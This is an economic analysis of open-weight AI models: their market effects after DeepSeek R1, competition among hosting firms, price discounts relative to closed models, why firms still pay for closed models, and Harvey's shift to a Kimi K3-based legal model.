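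American share prices in January 2025 look like the "after" column with no growth in use. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies at more than $1 trillion, at least five times the gain that Zhao estimated for AI users. Some of the difference may have gone to private companies and customers, but investors probably misjudged demand, which would account for most of it. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Investors could also have misjudged the effect on AI users, whose shares they repriced in the same week.

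### Open, cheap and surprising at once

R1 was open, very cheap and a technical surprise from a company few investors had heard of. An equally good closed model at the same price would also have raised the value of firms that use AI, so the 1.2% does not isolate the value of openness.

Most of Zhao's results do little to distinguish between the three explanations. Financially constrained firms would welcome a cheap model whether or not they could download it. Chip-makers' losses are consistent with an explanation based on costs. Even DeepSeek's appearance in GitHub code is ambiguous, since a program can call DeepSeek's API without its developers downloading the weights. Firms could also gain by staying with their existing provider. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, noted that OpenAI had cut its prices twice within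 days.

The extra gain for firms with secrets most strongly suggests that the open weights mattered, because a cheap closed model would still have required these firms to send their data to somebody else. The evidence would be stronger if Zhao had been able to identify firms that had banned ChatGPT over data leaks, instead of relying on research spending and industry, which also pick out technology companies.

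ChatGPT's release is a useful comparison because the model was closed. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises a study in which the shares of firms whose workers' tasks were most exposed to generative AI outperformed those of the least exposed firms by about 5% in the two weeks after the launch. That study measures exposure differently from Zhao's, so the 5% can't be compared directly with Zhao's 1.2%. But both results suggest that investors value firms that use AI more highly after an impressive release, whether the model is open or closed.

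Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, makes it easier to separate the effects of openness and low cost. Moonshot promised to publish the weights but charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, much nearer to the prices of leading closed models. In Taboga's comparison of the two market reactions, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but Nvidia fell only 4.6% after K3, against 17% after R1. The largest losses after K3 were at two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). This supports the view that low cost drove the chip sell-off after R1. The evidence is weak, because renewed fighting between America and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares affected markets on the same days, and Taboga does not claim a causal effect. Nobody seems to have repeated Zhao's comparison of AI users for K3. If exposed firms with secrets also gained after K3, that would be much stronger evidence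 that openness mattered.

### Adoption and investment after R1

If R1 had quickly changed which models firms use, the change should appear in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models and lets customers switch easily. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American developers handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share had dropped to 23%, though their traffic had grown nearly fortyfold since R1. That drop came too late to credit to R1 alone, but R1 may have contributed indirectly. It pushed low-cost open models to the forefront of China's AI industry, as Baptista (2026) reported in *A year on from DeepSeek shock*, and many of the models that later won customers came from China.

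Ordinary businesses shifted less toward open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, on what its customers pay for AI. In January 2026, 4.5% of the customers buying AI paid for platforms that serve open models, and 6.1% did in July. These figures leave out firms that run models on their own machines, which are the firms Zhao's privacy argument is about.

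In the week of the sell-off, venture capitalists told Fortune (2025) that R1 might make them rethink their support for closed developers and invest more in companies building applied tools. But two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, took more than 60% of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). That does not rule out a boom in application start-ups, because one OpenAI funding round can be larger than thousands of small ones combined.

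## Prices and new hosting firms in the market for open models

DeepSeek set a price for R1, but because the weights were public, any company with enough computing power could run the model and sell access for less. Closed models have fewer sellers. Only Google sells Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude on terms agreed with Anthropic.

### Why hosts should compete the price down

Suppose a hosting firm rents a server for $20 an hour, and the server produces 10 million tokens an hour when it is busy, so each million tokens costs the host $2. If the host charges $10, a rival can rent the same kind of server, load the same weights and charge $8. The first host can then drop to $6, and the price cuts can continue until the price is only a little above $2. None of the hosts has to recover the cost of training, because the developer paid for that. A server that is busy only half the time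 costs $4 per million tokens, so a host with many customers can undercut one with few.

Competition is weaker if customers care about more than price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared hosts of the same open models and found that 14% of the time a host produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest one. Hosts also differ in where they are based and what they do with customers' data. Some store a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but can change the answers, so two hosts of the same model may sell slightly different products.

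### How many hosts entered

Demirer and colleagues took most of their data from OpenRouter, whose customers are mainly start-ups and app developers, and checked many of the results against Microsoft Azure's records of its business customers. The number of hosts that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. During 2025, the number of models rose from 253 to 651 and the number of developers from 43 to 85. By the end of the year, 75 of those developers made open models. The number with closed models had stayed at 10 since April.

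These totals include models and hosts that have since disappeared. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) counted 41 hosts on OpenRouter's list in December 2024 and 74 in July 2026. Since 128 hosts had been on the list at some point, about fifty had left by July 2026.

Hosting is the clearest case of open releases bringing firms into a market. A specialist host such as Together AI mostly sells access to open models and would have little to offer without them, whereas a start-up that built on Llama could have rented GPT-4 instead. Some entrants, such as Cerebras and Groq, already designed AI chips, and open models gave them something to run on those chips for paying customers.

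The new hosts concentrated on a few popular models. In late 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one. A firm that builds on one of those 137 can buy from only one host, much like a customer of a closed model, unless it is willing to run the model itself.

### Identical weights at different prices

Prices for the same open model vary widely, whereas sellers of the same closed model charge almost identical prices, probably because their contracts with the developer require it. Zhang and colleagues studied 43 open models sold by their developer and at least two other hosts. The developer charged more than the cheapest host 86% of the time, and its price was typically 3.7 times as high. Alibaba had the largest gap, charging nearly six times as much as the cheapest host. Moonshot charged about 23% more and DeepSeek 11% more, so their customers had much less to gain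 by switching hosts.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly customers respond to price by comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for each host's usual popularity. A host sold about 1.11% more tokens when its price was 1% lower. This figure, the price elasticity of demand, has a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

An elasticity of 1.11 gives a host little reason to cut prices. Suppose it sells 100 billion tokens a month at $1 per million and spends 50 cents per million to run the model. Its revenue is $100,000 and its profit is $50,000. If it cuts the price by 10%, sales rise to about 112 billion tokens and revenue to $101,200, but running costs rise to $56,200 and profit falls to $45,000. By the standard formula for a profit-maximising seller,

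(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ 1.11 = 0.90,

so the host should charge about ten times its running cost. That is hard to square with a market in which several dozen firms can sell the same weights.

The estimate probably understates how much customers respond to prices when they have time to switch. It relies on day-to-day price changes, and customers may take weeks to notice a cheaper host and test it. A cheap host may also run out of the computing power it needs to serve everyone who wants to switch. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price.

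The elasticity also bears on whether cheaper AI raises total spending. Some of the tokens that a cheaper host gains come from other hosts, so demand in the market as a whole must be less elastic than 1.11. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. Over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, although better models and new uses account for much of that growth.

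### A thousandfold fall in price

The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Such a fall would take a price from $30 per million tokens to 3 cents. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report roughly the same fall in the 2026 version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

Few customers saw their own prices fall a thousandfold. That figure compares the price of GPT-4 when no other model matched it with the lowest price among all the models that later did. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the average price of a given level of capability, holding features such as speed fixed, fell by 71% a year, or by a factor of about twelve over two years.

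Almost all of this fall came from new models. The average price of models already on sale fell by 14% a year, but it rose by 11% when Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to heavily used models. A firm that chose a model in 2024 and stayed with it would have missed most of the savings.

The leading models change quickly, and a firm has to test each new one on its own work before switching, so getting the savings takes repeated effort. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens that month, up from about 30% in September, and in February none of them had been released yet. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. Most firms don't spread their work across many models. About half of Azure's customers used more than one model in a month by mid-2025, but most of those sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model.

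### How much of the discount comes from openness

Open models cost much less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues estimated the gap across 152 models with an equation of this form:

log(price) = a + b × benchmark score + d × open + controls.

Here "open" is 1 for an open model and 0 for a closed one. The controls include the model's age, its developer and how much text it can take in at once. With these controls, d is −2.00. Since e^−2.00 is 0.135, an open model costs 13.5% as much as a comparable closed one, a discount of about 87%. If the closed model costs $2 per million tokens, the open one would cost about 27 cents. The discount is 85% to 91% in other versions of the equation and about 90% in the journal article.

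Benchmarks may overrate open models. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index around private tests in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell nine points further behind the best closed model. In the equation, each extra point of benchmark score is associated with a price about 5.2% higher. If benchmarks overrated every open model by nine points, the corrected value of d would be −2.00 + 9 × 0.052 = −1.53, a discount of 78%. The correction is rough because the index has changed since the study, but it suggests that inflated scores explain only a small part of the gap. They matter more to a firm whose work needs something that benchmarks hardly measure, such as reliability over a long task. Closed developers may also offer better customer support, and a well-known name may reassure cautious buyers.

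The developer's strategy could explain more of the discount, because a company behind its rivals has reason both to publish its weights and to charge little. The equation partly controls for this with a comparison of open and closed models from the same developer, which barely changes the discount. But that comparison covers only developers that sell both kinds, and they may choose to publish the models that would have sold for little anyway.

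Some low prices are also temporary. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of its V4 Flash model in August 2026, after customers had adopted it. Google had more than tripled the price of the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash a year earlier, so closed models can have introductory prices too. But open weights give customers some protection, because other hosts can keep selling the model at the old price if it covers their costs.

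Comparing developers' prices with those of other hosts comes closest to isolating the effect of openness, since the weights are the same and only the seller changes. Because Alibaba had published its weights, customers could get its models from other hosts for about a sixth of its price. DeepSeek's customers could save only 10% by switching. Customers moving to other hosts therefore explain little of DeepSeek's low prices, although the threat that they might leave could have held its prices down. Even in Alibaba's case, the cheapest host may be slower, or may be selling below cost to win customers.

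By late 2026, the best open models were no longer reliably cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs the same as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How a closed developer should respond

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) model a developer selling to customers with many different tasks. A customer's benefit from task i depends on how much it values a good result, w, and on the tokens it uses:

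benefit = w × x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ,

where x is input tokens, y is output tokens, z is the amount of fine-tuning and b is the quality of the model without any. The exponents add up to less than one, so each extra token helps less than the one before. The developer knows this formula but can't see what any customer's tasks are worth.

The developer can manage without that information, because one number captures a customer's overall demand. For a customer with s tasks of equal value, the number is

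w × s^(1 − α − β).

Suppose α + β = 0.5. A law firm with 25 tasks worth $4 each scores 4 × √25 = 20. A retailer with 100 tasks worth $2 each scores 2 × √100 = 20. If tokens sell at cost, both firms buy the same total number of tokens. The developer can therefore offer a menu of token budgets and let each customer choose one.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin add open competitors in a later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*. The Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, summarises the result in *How should AI be priced?* (2026). Customers who place a low value on AI move to the cheap open model, and those who value it most stay with the closed one. The closed model's developer should cut prices for customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two models.

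A simplified example shows why the price cuts go to the middle. Three customers each pay a developer $3,000 a month for a closed model, and each costs the developer $1,000 a month to serve. Then a host offers an open model that does the same work, less well, for $500 a month. Each customer will now pay at most $500 a month for the closed model, plus whatever its better results are worth to that customer.

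| Customer | Value of the better results | Most it will now pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | $200 | $700 | Leaves, since serving it costs $1,000 |
| Middle | $1,500 | $2,000 | Stays if its price falls to $2,000 |
| High value | $10,000 | $10,500 | Stays at $3,000 |

If the developer must charge everyone the same price, charging $3,000 keeps only the high-value customer and earns $2,000 in profit. Charging $2,000 keeps two customers but earns the same profit. If the developer can charge the middle customer $2,000 and the high-value customer $3,000, it earns $3,000 in profit. To do that, it needs a cheaper offer that the high-value customer won't want, such as a plan with a usage cap or a less capable model.

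Chat subscriptions already work roughly like this, with several plans at different prices. AI companies have less room to vary prices on their APIs. TSE notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge software developers a flat price per token with no volume discount, and suggests that these companies want growth more than immediate profit. On an API, they would have to offer middle customers a cheaper model. GPT-6.1 Sol, at Kimi's price, looks like such an offer, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for that price.

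Firms seem to rarely cut the list prices of existing models. In the eight weeks after R1's release, Zhang and colleagues counted 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter. Five were DeepSeek's own and three were Meta's. The models priced furthest above DeepSeek's became 9% cheaper on average. OpenAI's two quick cuts that January were therefore unusual. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that most closed models keep their launch price until they disappear.

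Competition from open models mainly lowers prices for firms willing to switch to an open model or a newer closed one, while firms that need the best closed model pay full price. Large companies may have negotiated discounts after DeepSeek released R1, but OpenRouter's data would not include those discounts.

### What better open models do to closed ones

Zhang and colleagues found that the typical model ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss. The typical model's revenue in dollars held up much better, because total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same year.

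Those rivals include both open and closed models. To estimate the effect of open ones alone, Zhang and colleagues imagine that every closed developer stops improving while open models keep up with the advance of the technology. Each closed developer would then lose revenue share at a yearly rate of

sensitivity of demand to capability × open models' share × yearly growth in capability.

The three estimates are 2.74, 0.19 (open models' share) and 1.03. Their product is about 0.53, which corresponds to a loss of 41% a year. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the capability gap between the best model and the best open model roughly halved. In the calculation, narrowing the gap by that amount raises open models' share from 19% to 39% and the yearly loss from 41% to 66%.

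Downstream firms gain when open alternatives to closed models improve, including some firms that stay with closed models until the alternatives are good enough. Zhang and colleagues estimate the gain at between 18% and 49% of yearly spending on paid models. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how sensitive customers are to price, which cannot be determined from the data.

These figures illustrate a possible effect rather than measure an actual one. The calculation starts from the market of early 2026, then narrows the gap again by the amount it had already narrowed. The 19% is also a poor stand-in for open models' share, because it consists of free services, minor models and others that the researchers could not match to benchmark data, while popular open models with a price count among the competitors. That share was lower after May 2025 than before it, even though open models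 were catching up over the period as a whole.

### Do end customers pay less?

No study seems to have measured whether downstream firms pass savings on models to their own customers. For many products the effect would be hard to see. If the claims company takes in $500,000 a month and saves $9,000 by moving from Claude Fable 5.2 to Kimi, it saves 1.8% of its revenue, and passing on all of that would take $36 off a $2,000 subscription. Researchers would do better to study products like a programming tool that spends 40% of its revenue on models, which could cut its prices by 20% if its model costs halved.

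Savings can also reach customers without a price cut. GitHub sells subscriptions to Copilot, a programming assistant, with a monthly allowance that customers can spend on many models. If those models became cheaper, GitHub could enlarge the allowance and keep the subscription price the same.

Downstream firms seem to have used much of the fall in prices to buy better models. Over 2025, the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens, while the median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues found that, over a longer period, the average price paid fell by 17% a year, compared with 71% for a given level of capability. Firms are also using more tokens for each job. The average request from coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. At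 a constant price per token, each request would have cost nearly three times as much. End customers may therefore have received better answers more often than lower bills, though none of these figures include what those customers paid.

Many application firms are also too young for their prices to be a good guide to their costs. Demirer and colleagues, in a journal article quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, describe most applications as still in their infancy, with billions of dollars of venture capital behind the start-ups developing them. A start-up that sells below cost may use a cheaper model to reduce its losses. An established seller, such as the legal software company Harvey, could keep the saving as profit until a competitor forces its prices down.

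## Why many firms still pay for closed models

In the summer of 2025, open models accounted for only about 21% of the tokens OpenRouter's customers used and 4% of their spending, even though an open model can cost about 90% less than a comparable closed one. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that many of these customers paid for a closed model when an open one cost less and scored higher on benchmarks.

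Open models' 4% share of spending partly reflects their low price. If they cost an eighth as much per token as closed models and handled half of all tokens, they would still account for only 11% of spending. It is harder to explain why firms chose closed models for four-fifths of their tokens.

### How Nagle and Yue compared models

Nagle and Yue recorded the daily use of each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and the price each host charged. They used the lowest price when several hosts sold the same model. They matched the models to scores on three tests: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects) and LiveCodeBench (problems from programming contests). A fourth score came from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

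Weighted by use, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA. To see whether price and quality could explain the difference in use, Nagle and Yue estimated an equation of this form for July 2025:

log(tokens) = a + b × log(price) + c × benchmark scores + d × open + error.

Their estimates of d run from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, an open model had 63% to 88% less use than a closed model with the same price and scores. The result is no longer statistically significant when they let benchmark scores have different effects for open and closed models. Open models also far outnumber closed ones, so each open model would get fewer tokens even if customers had no preference between the two kinds.

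### Rebuilding the $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue then asked what customers would save by switching. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million input tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 and cost $0.18. A customer would have saved $1,820 by sending a billion input tokens to Qwen instead of GPT-4.1.

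Adding up such savings gave 57% of all spending on OpenRouter if customers switched to the highest-scoring open model, 80% if they switched to the cheapest one that still beat their closed model, and 70.6% if they chose the best value for money. To get from OpenRouter to the whole market, Nagle and Yue started from an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that customers spent $8.6 billion on model APIs in the first half of 2025. They assumed exponential growth and arrived at $35.1 billion for the year. The saving is therefore

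0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion.

If spending had stayed level in the second half of the year, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the saving $12.1 billion. Other ways of measuring the market push the figure up instead:

| Assumption | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate | $24.8 billion |
| Customers pick the highest-scoring open model | $20.1 billion |
| Customers pick the cheapest suitable open model | $28.1 billion |
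| Market size inferred from OpenAI's API revenue | $42.6 billion |
| No growth in the second half of 2025 (recalculated) | $12.1 billion |
| No open model can replace Anthropic's (recalculated) | about $5 billion |

The estimated saving depends most on the assumption that an open model with a higher benchmark score can do the same job. Anthropic took 62% of the revenue of the ten largest developers on OpenRouter in one week of September. If open replacements cost a tenth as much, Anthropic's customers would account for about 56 of the 70.6 percentage points of saving. Many of those customers were using Claude to write software. LiveCodeBench tests models on short contest problems, so its scores are a poor guide to whether another model could work through a large collection of existing code. If the customers were right that no other model could do this, most of the saving disappears.

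The calculation also assumes that the open model would use as many tokens as the closed one, but it can use far more. On the benchmark in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), the open Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning before it answered, wrote about ten times as many output tokens as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol. A run cost $0.83 with Qwen and $0.61 with Sol, even though Qwen's price per token was lower. With reasoning turned off, a Qwen run cost $0.18.

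Nagle and Yue also calculated that if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would together pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. The figure is small partly because few tokens went to open models, and partly because many open models had cheap closed rivals, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Customers could therefore have saved some of the $24.8 billion by switching to a newer closed model, and that total measures the cost of using the wrong model more than the value of openness.

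### Customers who stay with one family of models

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a study of earlier OpenRouter data, suggests that customers see models as less interchangeable than benchmarks imply. It covers daily use from January to April 2025, when Anthropic and Google released three popular models. After Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. When Google launched the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the rivals Fradkin examined lost noticeable traffic, which suggests that the new model mostly attracted new work.

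Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens against $3) and scored higher on a programming benchmark (73% against 60%). Fradkin considers several possible reasons, including quality that benchmarks miss, brand, and programming tools that work better with Claude, but cannot tell from the data which of them mattered. The study covers three releases on a fast-growing platform, so a small loss of traffic at a rival would have been hard to detect.

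Fradkin also found that popular applications use several models at once. In the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek also had substantial use. The chat application Shapes Inc relied mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this variety may come from users preferring different models. Still, a firm can use an open model for some of its work and keep paying for a closed one, so a low open share does not mean that most firms have rejected open models.

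### Most of the tokens, a seventh of the money

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a large gateway that passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for 14% of estimated spending. Their share of tokens has since passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

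These shares imply a price. Open models had 14% of the spending on 56% of the tokens, and other models had 86% on 44%, so the price of an open token relative to a closed one was

(14 ÷ 56) ÷ (86 ÷ 44) = 0.25 ÷ 1.95 = 0.13,

or about one-eighth. The same calculation gives quite different answers for the two months before. The June shares come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the July ones from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

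| 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

The multiple fell in July largely because customers started using Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, open models that cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. The multiple depends on which models people use, so it doesn't compare the prices of an open and a closed model doing the same work. In July, nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens went to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small, cheap model popular for personal assistants. Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending on coding agents, where a mistake can be much more expensive.

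A price gap this large can also exist between closed models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in early September, OpenAI's two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and 71% of its revenue. On average, a token from these two models therefore cost about 6.6 times as much as one from OpenAI's other models, which were also closed.

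Vercel also estimates spending from the developers' list prices, so its figures don't reflect negotiated discounts. Its open share counts only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves, which leaves out, for example, a copy of Llama that another company hosts. It also leaves out models that firms run on their own machines, because that usage doesn't pass through Vercel's gateway. Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*

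Anthropic's models received 64% of August's spending on this gateway, and all the other models outside Vercel's open group received 22% combined. Explaining why firms there pay for closed models therefore mostly means explaining why they pay for Claude.

### When better results are worth eight times the price

When failures are expensive to fix, a slightly more reliable model can be worth a much higher price. Suppose a programming job costs $8 in tokens with a closed model and $1 with an open one. If either model fails, a programmer spends an hour fixing the problem, which costs the firm $100. The closed model is worth the extra $7 if it fails at least 7 percentage points less often, since 0.07 × $100 = $7.

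There is good evidence that closed models are better at hard tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared GPQA results with the cost of running the test and found that open models gave the best results at low and middle budgets, while closed models made the fewest errors overall. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that either kind could handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that open models reached longer tasks about four months after closed ones. Those estimates use the length of task that a model completes half the time, so a firm that needs a 95% success rate would reach the limit on much shorter tasks. Closed models also did better in Amazon's tests on its private business tasks, by more than public benchmarks would suggest.

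In *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z studied the marketplace's records and found only a weak relation between a model's price and its use. They concluded that customers use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large amounts of cheaper work. The Vercel data fit that conclusion, but the weak relation alone does not prove it. Better models usually cost more, so customers who care a lot about both price and quality could produce the same pattern.

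### The cost of finding out

Changing models on a gateway takes one line of code, but checking that the new model does the work as well as the old one is expensive. The forty-person insurance-claims company would save $9,000 a month by moving from Claude Fable 5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If two engineers, each costing $15,000 a month, needed two months to test Kimi and rewrite the company's prompts, the switch would cost $60,000 and take almost seven months to pay for itself. By then the company would probably have newer models to consider. A firm with a hundred times the traffic would recover the same cost in about two days.

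Large users should therefore switch first, and interviews in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) support this. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models appeal to businesses that have finished experimenting and now want to cut costs at scale. Fitz Nowlan, a vice-president at the software company SmartBear, said the firm had largely ignored costs for a year and a half while it looked for valuable uses of AI. It was now testing whether open models could do some of that work for less.

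The gateway data also fit this pattern. Kitson reports that the average price per token fell by 23% in August, but by only 7.6% for the typical team using more than 10 million tokens a month. A few very large users may have done most of the switching, although new customers who started with cheap models would produce a similar gap.

Nagle and Yue do not subtract switching costs from their $24.8 billion estimate. Nagle acknowledged the omission in an interview for Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, saying that firms "build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model". Taboga argues that firms paid the 2025 premium partly to avoid these migration costs, but that they will accept them once the price gap is large enough.

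Staff and hardware are a bigger obstacle for firms that want to run a model themselves. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the software company Tanium, told Kulp that a firm must first choose a model, decide how to host it and pick the tasks to start with. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) reports similar complaints about set-up from members of an online forum for running models at home. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens locally cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest API, but that comparison ignores the price of the computer and the owner's time. Hardware cannot explain the choices Nagle and Yue observed, because OpenRouter's customers rent open and closed models alike.

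### Trust, legal worries and habit

Customers can hold a large developer responsible if something goes wrong, but they may not be able to do the same with a small hosting firm. Some firms also hesitate to use a model because of where it comes from. Kaur said that Chinese open models tend to perform better but was unsure whether Tanium should offer them to its customers. Nowlan was less worried because SmartBear wanted the models for technical steps where political bias would hardly matter.

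Privacy can count for or against open models. Nagle told Eastwood that some firms wrongly believe using an open model makes their private data public. Beltagy sees strong interest in open models from banks and healthcare companies, which want to run their own copies for privacy. A firm that rents an open model still has good reason to ask who hosts it.

Habit is harder to observe. The best evidence for it in Nagle and Yue may be that customers were still using Claude 3.7 Sonnet heavily in the summer of 2025, after Anthropic had launched its better successor, Claude Sonnet 4. *State of AI* puts the average cost of each at about $2 per million tokens. Anthropic sold both models, so legal worries and distrust of unfamiliar companies can't explain why customers stayed with the older one. That leaves inattention, the cost of testing the new model, or a liking for how the old one behaved.

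Nagle believes that misconceptions and inattention matter a lot, and he advises firms to review their choice of model regularly. He is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which Meta commissioned to produce the 2025 review of open models. That connection is a reason to check his interpretation against other evidence, though the OpenRouter figures do not depend on it.

### Which firms are making a mistake?

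A firm that pays for a closed model is making a mistake if it would switch to an open one after seeing both do its own work. But if the closed model gives better results on that work, or the firm values having a large supplier to hold responsible, the firm is paying for something that benchmarks don't measure.

Vercel's customers mostly look like the second kind. According to Vercel, three in four teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026 moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models. When Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price of Claude Fable 5, nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 reduced their use of it within a month, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. These customers considered price and still chose Anthropic. They could be overrating a familiar brand, as some of Fradkin's Claude users may have done, but they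 could have switched to cheap alternatives by changing one line of code, and they were already using some of those alternatives for other work.

Ordinary businesses are further behind in adopting open models, so mistakes are more likely among them. Vaughan-Nichols reports that on the August day when open models handled a record 62% of the gateway's tokens, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that enterprise adoption was still early. Scott Likens, an AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that clients often asked about open models but were not yet using them at scale. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, described the growth in business spending on open models as "marginal but meaningful", with jumps whenever a new Chinese model attracts attention. If firms adopt open models because a new one is in the news, some of them could probably have saved money by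 switching earlier.

An experiment could measure how often firms overpay for closed models by mistake. Researchers would offer a random selection of firms a free comparison between their current closed model and an open one. Each firm's staff would judge the results on its own prompts. Firms that switched after finding the open model just as good had been overpaying. Researchers could ask any that stayed despite finding it just as good what else they were paying for. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but SmartBear is running a version of it internally and plans to send some of its prompts to open models if the savings justify it.

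## Harvey's move from rented models to one built on Kimi K3

Harvey sells AI software that lawyers use to draft documents, review contracts and search case files. It has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). Until August 2026, its software ran on models rented from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

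Harvey updated its AI agents in March 2026, and customers began to use them much more. The company processed 1 trillion tokens in January and about 13 trillion in June, according to Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*. By September, Harvey said usage had risen twentyfold that year.

Revenue grew much more slowly than use. Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. It turned positive again after Harvey released Tenet, a legal model built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and made other changes to how it used AI. These margins come from a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources, cited in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Harvey declined to comment on specific financial figures.

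### How far model costs had to fall

For every $100 of revenue, a 50% margin means that delivering the product costs $50, and a margin of minus 50% means that it costs $150. Some of that money pays for things other than models, such as servers and customer support. If those other costs stayed the same per $100 of revenue, model costs rose by $100. The fall needed to break even depends on how large the other costs were:

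| Other costs | Model costs in January | Model costs in June | Break-even model costs | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 33% |
| $20 | $30 | $130 | $80 | 38% |
| $35 | $15 | $115 | $65 | 43% |

The token figures suggest that the last row is nearest the truth. Sourcery puts annual recurring revenue at $100 million in August 2025 and just over $300 million in June 2026. If it grew steadily, it rose about 1.7-fold between January and June, while token use rose 13-fold, so tokens per dollar of revenue rose about 7.5-fold. At a constant price per token, model costs per $100 of revenue would also have risen 7.5-fold. An increase of $100 is then 6.5 times the January figure, which gives

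100 ÷ 6.5 = $15 in January and $115 in June.

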